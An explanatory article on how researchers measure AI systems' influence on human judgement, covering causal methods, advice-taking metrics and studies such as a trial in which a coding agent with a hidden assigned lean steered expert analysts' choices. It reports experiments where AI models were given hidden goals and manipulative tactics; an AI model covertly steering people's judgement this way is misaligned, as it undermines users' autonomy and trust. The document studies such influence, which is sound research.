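# How AI systems' influence on human judgement is measured and traced to its causes

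## What does it mean to say that an AI system changed someone's judgement?

An AI system influences a person's judgement when that person judges differently with the system than they would have without it. The judgement may be a doctor's choice of treatment, a judge's ruling on bail, a voter's view of a policy or an analyst's forecast. In most such settings the system advises and a person decides, so the advice does good or harm mainly through its effect on that person's decision. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) base their account of medical decision support on the idea that the algorithm's recommendation affects the patient only through the physician's decision.

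Influence in this sense differs from how often people agree with the AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians a series of difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and withheld the AI's advice on one case picked at random. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions. Without advice, physicians chose the same treatment in 8.0% of decisions, so the influence is the difference of 18.8 percentage points. Advice can also influence physicians who don't accept it. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a plan one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without the AI. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but counting only accepted recommendations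 would miss such an effect.

The definition also covers more than persuasion. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute speaks of a system that convinces a person to act. But an analyst who stops reading the files because an AI has summarised them may reach a different decision even though nothing convinced her to.

### Potential outcomes and randomisation

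In an invented example, 1,000 analysts at a firm review the same troubled project, and each must decide whether to halt it. Half of them, chosen at random, have an AI system that recommends halting, and the rest work alone. Of the analysts working alone, 30% (150 of 500) decide to halt the project, compared with 59% (295 of 500) of those with the AI.

Each analyst has two potential outcomes, which are the judgement she would make with the AI, Y(1), and the judgement she would make without it, Y(0). If we score halting as 1 and continuing as 0, the AI's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is 1 if the AI changes her judgement from continuing to halting, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it changes her judgement from halting to continuing. Holland (1986) sets out this model in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credits it to the statistician Donald Rubin. He uses the term "Fundamental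 Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both values for the same person. If an analyst has the AI, we can observe her Y(1) but not her Y(0).

One way to measure the effect of advice is to ask a person for her judgement before and after she receives it. Holland gives two conditions under which this works. The response must not depend on when it is measured, and the first measurement must not affect the second. A light switch meets both conditions, but a person who has read a file, formed a view and written it down probably meets neither. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and answered again, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. A before-and-after gain like this includes any improvement from a second look alone, so separating the two effects requires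 a control group that also answers twice, without the analysis.

The other way round the problem gives up on the individual and asks about the average. The total effect is the average difference between judgements made with the AI and judgements made without it, by every route together:

Total effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Each average is over all 1,000 analysts, but the firm observes Y(1) only for the 500 with the AI and Y(0) only for the 500 without it. Because the firm assigned the AI at random, each group resembles the full 1,000 in caution, experience, tiredness and other traits, apart from chance differences. The estimated total effect is therefore 59 − 30 = 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points for a firm of this size.

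Suppose instead that analysts chose whether to use the AI, and that the cautious ones did. Without the AI, these users would have halted 40% of the time, and the non-users 20%. If the AI raises the users' rate by 29 points, the firm observes 69% among users and 20% among non-users, a gap of 49 points. Twenty of those points would exist without the AI, because the users were more cautious to begin with. Holland calls the raw gap the "prima facie" causal effect, and it equals the true effect only when assignment is independent of the potential outcomes.

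The estimand is the quantity a study aims to estimate, and *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to define it without reference to any statistical model. In the halting example, it is the average effect of having this AI, rather than working alone, on whether these analysts halt this project. Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from observable data under stated assumptions. Randomisation provides most of what identification requires in this example, but we must also assume that the advice given to one analyst does not reach a colleague who is supposed to be working alone.

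That assumption may not hold. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computed risk assessment at a randomly chosen subset of bail hearings. The unit of analysis is the hearing, and the same judge decides with and without the assessment, so what the judge learns in one case could affect the next decision. They restricted the analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible.

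The average effect also does not show how many individual judgements changed. The 29-point difference could mean that 29 analysts in every 100 switched to halting and nobody else changed. But the two percentages would be the same if all 30 who would have halted without the AI reacted against it and continued, while 59 others switched to halting. In that extreme case, the AI would have changed 89 judgements in every 100. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, and Holland warns that where effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the person one cares about.

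### Compared with what?

"Without the AI" still has to be defined. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so changing the comparison condition changes the effect being estimated. The first row below repeats the example, and the halting rates in the other rows are invented. In every row, 59% of analysts halt when they have the AI.

| What the other analysts have | Share who halt | Effect of the AI | Question answered |
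|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30% | +29 points | Does access to this AI change decisions? |
| A human adviser who recommends halting | 52% | +7 points | Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI? |
| A search engine | 41% | +18 points | Does the AI change decisions more than looking things up does? |
| The same AI, recommending that the project continue | 18% | +41 points | How much depends on which option the AI favours? |

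The right comparison depends on the question being asked. A firm deciding whether to buy the system needs the comparison in the first row, or the third if its analysts already search the web. Someone worried about whoever controls the recommendation needs the one in the last row.

Published experiments use all of these and more. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a book through either a search engine or a conversational AI, with a random fifth of the products marked for promotion. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), both groups had an AI, but one group's AI advised on every task and the other's sometimes withheld advice. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of the advice policy, not the effect of having an AI.

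Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment shows how much the answer can depend on this choice. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made an optimal decision 56.3% of the time, significantly more often than physicians who saw a list of options to avoid (42.9%). Neither group differed significantly from unaided physicians, who made an optimal decision 47.1% of the time.

Comparisons between AI and human advisers are harder to interpret when participants doubt that the human adviser is human. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how much of a £97 lottery prize they would donate to a malaria charity. Average donations were £25.80 after a chat with an AI, £28.30 after a chat with another participant and £30.40 with no advice, and no pair differed significantly. Only 64% of those who chatted with a human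 believed that they had, so for the rest the study compared an AI with a suspected AI. The result for donations held when the analysis excluded those who did not believe they had chatted with a human.

### Beliefs, choices and reasoning

The AI might change an analyst's belief (how likely she thinks the project is to fail), her choice (whether she halts it) or her reasoning (which records she opens, how long she thinks, what reasons she gives). Each has its own potential outcomes and total effect, and an effect on one is poor evidence of an effect on another.

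*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for separating belief from choice. Participants talked either with an AI that tried to persuade them to back a real petition or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across the 15 versions of the treatment in the first study, the increase in support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the increase in signing (r = 0.05), although 15 versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Instructing the AI to supply information raised its effect on support from 0.07 to 0.20 standardised units but left its effect on signing about the same.

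People's opinion of an adviser is separate from its effect on their judgement. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donated no differently.

To measure changes in reasoning, researchers need to record what people do before they answer. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) logged whether participants watched the part of a video that held the answer or just asked the AI. Between the first round and the third, 10% fewer watched it when the videos were short, and 15% more went straight to the AI. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It is not inevitable, since about two-thirds of participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026) opened every evidence document, perhaps because the documents sat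 beside the AI's verdict and took one click to read.

Broader research does not guarantee a better answer. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied the launch of an AI platform for financial analysts and found that adopters drew on 40% more distinct sources, but their forecast errors rose by 59%.

### Influence and harm

Good advice ought to change judgements. If the project in the example is doomed, the 29-point increase in halting is a benefit, and an effect of zero would mean that the firm had wasted its money. The size and direction of the total effect therefore don't show whether decisions improved.

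Influence can improve people's judgements, harm them, or leave their accuracy unchanged. Reading an AI's analysis probably helped the participants whose accuracy rose afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a harmful case, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If correct suggestions helped, these drops are larger than the harm relative to having no suggestion. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge agreed with the recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown them, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found the rate of misclassified cases unchanged.

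An AI system's influence can be unacceptable because of the means it uses, even if the outcome is good. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons for the person to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason. On their account, manipulation always involves a harm of process, but it involves a harm of outcome only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They gave one version of an AI a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, and gave another version only the goal. In conversations on public policy, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions shifted participants more than one-sided information cards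 did, but their effects did not differ significantly, so measuring only the size of the shift would not have revealed the difference in method.

### Pathways

A pathway is one route by which the AI changes a judgement, and a mediator is a variable that the AI changes and that in turn changes the judgement. Suppose the mediator is whether an analyst opens the project's cost records. In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from the AI to opening the records, and a second runs from opening the records to the decision to halt the project. A third runs directly from the AI to the decision and stands for every other route. A hidden common cause, such as an analyst's caution, has arrows to both the mediator and the decision, since cautious analysts open more records and also halt more projects. No arrow points into the AI, because a coin toss decided who got it. The coin toss does not remove the arrows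 from caution, so a mechanism is harder to establish than a total effect.

One possibility in the halting example is that the AI supplied new information, such as a key supplier's bankruptcy. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that when people explained in their own words why an AI had persuaded them in conversations about conspiracy theories, they mentioned facts and evidence far more often than the AI's trustworthiness.

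The analysts may instead trust the source and follow it regardless of the reasons it gives. Some participants in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* wrote that they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source, and others wrote that it had drawn their attention to a particular cue. Such accounts can suggest how the AI influenced participants, but people do not necessarily know what changed their judgement.

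A third possible pathway is that the person checks less. Psychologists have studied this for decades as automation bias, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* defines, following Mosier and colleagues, as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In this case, an analyst halts because she never reached the page that would have reassured her.

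The AI may also change her sense of who is to blame. Halting a project is easier to defend when a system recommended it. There is less evidence for this effect, and it is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* argues that uncritically accepting AI advice inappropriately transfers responsibility to the system. By contrast, one physician in the sepsis experiment reported spending longer on the patient because the AI felt like someone watching and judging.

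Any mixture of these pathways could produce the 29-point difference. Suppose the halting rate at each of five firms is 30% without the AI and 59% with it. At the first, all the extra halts come from news of the bankrupt supplier, which would have had the same effect in an email. At the second, the AI's message contains nothing new, and the analysts defer to it. At the third, they skip the cost records, and at the fourth, they already wanted to halt and the AI gives them an excuse. The fifth combines these pathways, or has some that work against each other, with new information adding 40 points and another pathway subtracting 11. The experiment would produce the same two percentages at every firm, but the effects of a change could differ. Requiring every analyst to open the cost records would shrink the AI's effect at the third firm and do nothing at the first. If the AI began to recommend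 halting sound projects, with no bad news to report, it would sway the second firm as strongly as before.

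## How is the size of the influence measured?

Researchers measure the total effect by comparing two groups of people. Many studies instead measure how far advice moves each person's judgement. In the usual set-up, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a participant (the judge) gives an estimate, receives advice from a person or an algorithm, and then gives a final estimate.

### Numerical estimates

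When the judgement is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst estimates that a project will take 100 days. An AI system estimates 160, and she settles on 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had moved to 160.

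Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best guess is their average, which means moving 50% of the way, so most of these people moved too little. In other cases, judging whether people moved the right amount requires a benchmark for the ideal use of advice. The search for published studies ended in February 2020, so the figures describe advice in general, not advice from today's chatbots.

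The formula breaks down in some cases, as these invented answers show.

| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0/0 | Undefined, although the advice may have made her more confident |
| 100 | 160 | 85 | −0.25 | She moved away from the advice |
| 100 | 160 | 175 | 1.25 | She went past the advice |
| 100 | 102 | 105 | 2.5 | A small change looks huge because the advice was so close |

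Studies differ in how they handle scores that are undefined or fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated undefined scores as missing and replaced those outside the range with the nearer limit. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* discarded both kinds. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* used absolute distances, so moving from 100 to 85 scores +0.25, the same as moving from 100 to 115.

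Such choices matter little when only 2% or 3% of answers are affected. But in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 26% of values fell outside the range, probably because participants answered on a continuous scale and could not easily reproduce an exact number. Replacing those values with 0 or 1 created almost all of the peaks at 0 and 1, so a reader of the adjusted data would conclude that many people either ignored the advice or adopted it completely.

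The measured influence also depends on how rounds are averaged. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses two summaries. One drops rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first estimate and takes a plain average of the rest. The other is a statistical fit that in effect weights each round by the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate. Suppose an analyst moves 0.9 of the way towards advice that is 10 days from her first estimate in one round, and 0.3 of the way towards advice that is 60 days from it in another. The plain average is 0.60, and the weighted average is 0.32.

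### Choices between options

The weight of advice is little help with a yes-or-no decision, where a person either adopts the advice or doesn't. Researchers count decisions instead. In another invented example, an analyst decides whether to halt each of 100 projects, then sees an AI's recommendation for each and decides again. Her first decisions are right for 70 projects, and the AI's recommendations are right for 80.

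| Her first decision | AI's recommendation | Projects | Her final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches on 4, keeps 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 8, keeps 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 |

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, which here is (60 + 4 + 8 + 10) / 100 = 82%. It is a poor measure of influence, because she already agreed with the AI on 70 projects before she saw its recommendations. If she had ignored every recommendation, the agreement rate would still be 70%.

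The switch rate covers only the 30 projects on which she and the AI initially disagreed. She switched on 12 of them, or 40%. This measures change, but it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one.

Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and override wrong advice, and two further measures score these separately. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the formulas, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues:

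Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice = 8/20 = 40%

Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice = 6/10 = 60%

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. The analyst's overall accuracy rose only from 70% to 74%, which does not show her 12 missed corrections or her 4 new errors. Casolin and colleagues report that Schemmer's group found that explaining which features of a case lay behind the AI's recommendation helped people accept good advice (relative AI reliance) but made no significant difference to how well they rejected bad advice (relative self-reliance).

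Both scores use only part of the data. The analyst's relative self-reliance is based on ten decisions, so one more switch would lower it by ten points. Both scores also require a right answer. When there is none, researchers can randomly assign which option the AI favours.

### How far the measures disagree

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to measure it. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten used the two relative scores, and two used a scheme based on how far the technology dominates the user.

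The choice can change the result a great deal. On the traditional view, over-reliance means ending up in agreement with wrong advice. The analyst did so on 14 of 20 occasions, or 70%. But on ten of those she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. If we leave them out, as the relative scores do, wrong advice misled her on 4 of 10 occasions, or 40%. The review's own appendix defines over-reliance as those 4 switches divided by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 13%. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, which would turn 0.5 into 2.)

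The terms also conflict. When a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance scheme.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows the disagreement in real data by applying a set of measures to four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The paper's influence index is the AI's agreement with a person's final decisions minus its agreement with that person's first decisions, both corrected for chance. In the analyst's case, if halting and continuing are equally common, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Her corrected agreement rises from (70 − 50) / 50 = 0.40 to (82 − 50) / 50 = 0.64, so the index is 0.24.

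| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all decisions | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement rate, but the influence index is the highest of the four in the X-ray study and zero in the MRI study. In the MRI study, the radiologists and the simulated AI would often agree without any influence because both were usually right. The radiologists were right about 79% of the scans unaided and the AI about 80%, so they would agree on about 67% of scans if their errors were unrelated.

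The exact values should be read with caution. Only seven orthopaedists took part in the X-ray study, with 12 images each. The overall MRI index of zero is also hard to reconcile with Campagner and colleagues' own breakdown, in which every subgroup has a positive index, from 0.03 to 0.18. The index rises when people follow advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

### Asking before the advice, or only after it

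Participants in all four medical studies gave a judgement before seeing the advice, as did those in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. The weight of advice, the switch rate and both relative scores all require that first judgement.

Asking for a first judgement can make the AI's effect harder to isolate. In the endoscopy study, doctors watched each video once without the AI and again with its markings, so the second look alone may have changed some answers. Suppose a control group answers twice without advice, and 5 in every 100 decisions move to the option the AI would have recommended. Then only about 7 of the analyst's 12 switches are due to the AI.

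Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice may make people stick to it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this anchoring among the possible reasons people give advice too little weight. Outside the laboratory, people often see an AI's answer before they have formed a view, so a study that asks for a first judgement may understate the AI's everyday influence.

The alternative is to ask participants only once and use a control group, as in the halting experiment. This avoids anchoring and repeated answers, but researchers cannot tell whose judgement changed.

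The choice of questions to ask twice can also affect the result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI and answer those five again. They recorded whether the AI persuaded each participant and how far the participant's confidence moved towards its position. When participants never learned the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. In two of the four experiments, the final question, which provided the main comparison, was among those the participant had been least sure about. Someone who was guessing may well give a different answer the second time, whatever the AI argues. That could inflate both percentages, but it does not explain why a record of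 errors did not make the AI less persuasive.

### Ratings before and after a conversation

Opinion ratings have a related problem, regression to the mean. If a rating is unusually high or low partly by chance, the next one will tend to be closer to the person's usual view. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. The AI then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise, so regression to the mean could look like persuasion.

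Suppose everyone's settled agreement with a claim is 50, but on any given occasion each person answers 40 or 60 at random. The AI argues for the claim with those who answered 40 and against it with those who answered 60. Even if the AI persuades nobody, both groups will average 50 when they answer again, and the study will record an average shift of 10 points towards the AI's side.

A control group can reveal this shift because its ratings drift back in the same way. Moore and colleagues had control participants rate one claim but discuss an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. People whose AI argued about the claim itself moved significantly further, whether they typed, spoke aloud or discussed a decision from their own lives. However, the sample sizes imply that the control group had only nine people, and the researchers recruited some groups at different times. The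 comparison supports the conclusion that the AI persuaded people, but it only roughly shows how much movement to subtract.

Moore and colleagues also asked participants for a new rating after each AI message. If a person's ratings run 30, 60, 55, 50, a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 20 but not the early jump and partial retreat. When the researchers sorted 84 participants by the path of their ratings, 44 had barely moved (about 4 points on average) and 40 had moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. However, the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so the two groups here don't prove that there are two kinds of people.

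Asking participants so often may itself change their answers, for instance by making them want to appear consistent. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of them only at the beginning and end.

### Whether people answer at all

All these measures assume that the person gives an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether AI advice changes the decision to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. A randomly chosen group had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely improve the answers.

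In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to consult the AI, but in the last, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Accuracy here is the share of all questions that participants answered correctly.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer: without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
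|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the unpaid half of experiment 3, the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 87% and lowered the share of correct answers by 17 points. Some participants must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have got right, not only to questions they would have left blank.

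Payment made people more careful in experiment 3. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without payment, and declined to answer more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would change the AI's effect on declining, but the effect was about as large with payment as without it. The percentages imply that people in the paid half of the experiment lost an average of about 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it.

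Only experiment 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it when participants weren't paid for accuracy, and 37.7 and 73.5 when they were. The drop in "I don't know" answers explains little of this difference. Even if every "I don't know" from unpaid participants without the AI had come with zero confidence, their other answers would have averaged only about 36. But asking about confidence may have affected the main result. Without the AI, unpaid participants answered "I don't know" only 17% of the time in this experiment, compared with 32% to 44% in the others, and the researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing.

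Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots right about films in the past has a reason to give the AI's answer, and several stronger models the researchers tried were often correct on five of the six questions. The experiments show the downside of deferring when the AI is wrong, but not that deferring was unreasonable given what participants knew.

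The results also do not show whether the AI would reduce "I don't know" answers as much if it were usually right, in which case answering more often could be an improvement. All six questions concerned film details, and the stakes were small. The researchers also did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. People may have declined to answer less often because they trusted the AI, because having an answer ready made it easy to submit one, or because a fluent reply made them less aware of their own uncertainty.

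## How can influence be measured when there is no right answer, and do people notice it?

Many professional decisions have no single right answer. For example, two competent analysts can define a farm's productivity differently without either making a mistake. Researchers can still measure an AI's influence on such a decision by randomising which option the AI supports.

### The random-lean design

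For each participant, a coin flip decides whether the AI favours option A or option B. Participants don't know about the coin flip. Researchers compare the share of people who choose A when the AI favours A with the share who choose A when it favours B. Because chance alone decides which option the AI favours, the gap between these shares estimates how much the AI's favouring an option affects people's choices on average.

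In the halting example, these shares were 59% and 18%, a gap of 41 percentage points. The same result can be expressed as a follow rate, the share of people who chose whatever the AI favoured. That was 59% for the lean towards halting and 82% for the lean towards continuing, an average of 70.5%. The two forms are related as follows:

Gap = follow rate for A − (1 − follow rate for B) = 2 × average follow rate − 1

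Here, 2 × 0.705 − 1 = 0.41. If a lean has no effect, the average follow rate is 50%, even if one option is much more popular. For example, if 80% of people would choose A whatever the AI argued, 80% would match a lean towards A and 20% would match a lean towards B.

A follow rate of 86% thus corresponds to a gap of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 points. Suppose the lean determines 72 of every 100 decisions and the other 28 would be the same either way. The coin will match half of those 28 by chance, giving 72 + 14 = 86 matches. If some people react against the AI and choose whatever it opposes, the lean must determine more than 72 decisions to produce the same gap.

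The gap compares people whose AI leaned one way with people whose AI leaned the other. In the halting example, the lean towards halting raised the halting rate 29 points above that of the unaided group, and the lean towards continuing lowered it 12 points below, giving a gap of 41 points. Without the unaided group, the firm couldn't tell how much each lean contributed. Both options must also be defensible. If one were plainly bad, people would reject it on its merits, and the gap would understate the AI's influence on open questions.

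### A trial with expert analysts

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin applied this design to professional data analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in October 2026. The trial tested the assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, according to Anthropic's accompanying summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

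The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. But they were new to farming, the subject of the data.

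A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a subsidised advice service, and about 40% joined. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service would be worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board did not say how to measure productivity. Participants had to estimate the effect from the cooperative's records, give a confidence interval and make a recommendation.

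On the way, they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | Options | Followed the lean | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not, or levels of productivity with statistical adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
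| Which farms the estimate covers | Farms that joined, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

Another coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending or discontinuing the service. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat this lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade inventing data or concealing unfavourable results, and they let the agent change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

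Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four quantities, meaning that they had publicly recorded what they planned to estimate.

| Registered quantity | Effect of the lean | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 | 60 to 83 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 | About −1 to 35 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 | About −5 to 51 |
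| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 | Wholly above about 20 |

The first interval comes from 新智元. The other three are approximations calculated from the p-values, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

The effect on the analytical decisions is large and clear. Its interval is slightly wider than the 62 to 82 that 200 unrelated decisions would produce, as expected when each person makes four. The effects on the recommendation are much less certain. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. This difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with an effect of 30 points as well as with no effect.

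In 38 cases, a participant stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Participants then changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. The 6% shows how often people change their minds without opposition. The sample is small, though, and some cases may come from the same person.

One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before involving the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions. The participant accepted its recommendation in a one-line reply.

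### From early choices to the final recommendation

The weak effect on the recommendation may be misleading, because the agent could also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Once participants had an estimate, comparing it with the threshold largely settled what they would recommend.

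Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lowest possible estimate is a 1% rise in productivity, and one option in each of the four pairs adds 1.5 percentage points. If the agent always leans towards the higher option and analysts follow it 86% of the time, they will choose an average of 3.44 higher options and estimate a rise of about 6.2%. If it always leans towards the lower option and they follow it just as often, they will choose an average of 0.56 higher options and estimate about 1.8%. Only the first group's estimate would clear the threshold, even if the agent never mentioned the recommendation.

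Herdağdelen and colleagues found evidence consistent with this chain. Among participants who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been correct 61% of the time.

They label this analysis exploratory because it was not one of the four registered estimates. Researchers who analyze their data in many ways will sometimes find a strong pattern by chance. The risk is greater here because four leans can combine in 16 ways, leaving about three participants per combination. A prediction rule fitted to so few people can pick up accidents of the sample. The 82% measures prediction, so it is not an effect of 82 points and can't be compared directly with the 86% follow rate.

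Coin flips set the leans, so if the pattern is real, the leans caused it. But this would not prove that they did so by changing the estimate, because an agent that argues for judging farms by their costs may also change how an analyst thinks about the value of the service.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial involved one task and 50 people. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the technology news site IT之家. With so few participants, that result rules out only large differences. It does not show that expertise offers no protection, especially as just under a third of participants had worked in analysis for two years or less.

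The German news site KIberblick notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their measures after seeing which ones give interesting results, and registering late gives less protection against this. Choosing measures this way seems unlikely to produce a gap of 72 points, but it could matter for smaller effects.

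Anthropic was also testing its own product, so it had an interest in how the results looked, although the main finding does not flatter the product. More importantly, the assigned leans may not resemble ordinary use, in which nobody tells the agent to take a side. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean and found that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent may therefore have leans too, but it might argue for them less persistently. If many teams use the same model, its usual choices could also produce agreement among analysts who believe they reached their conclusions independently.

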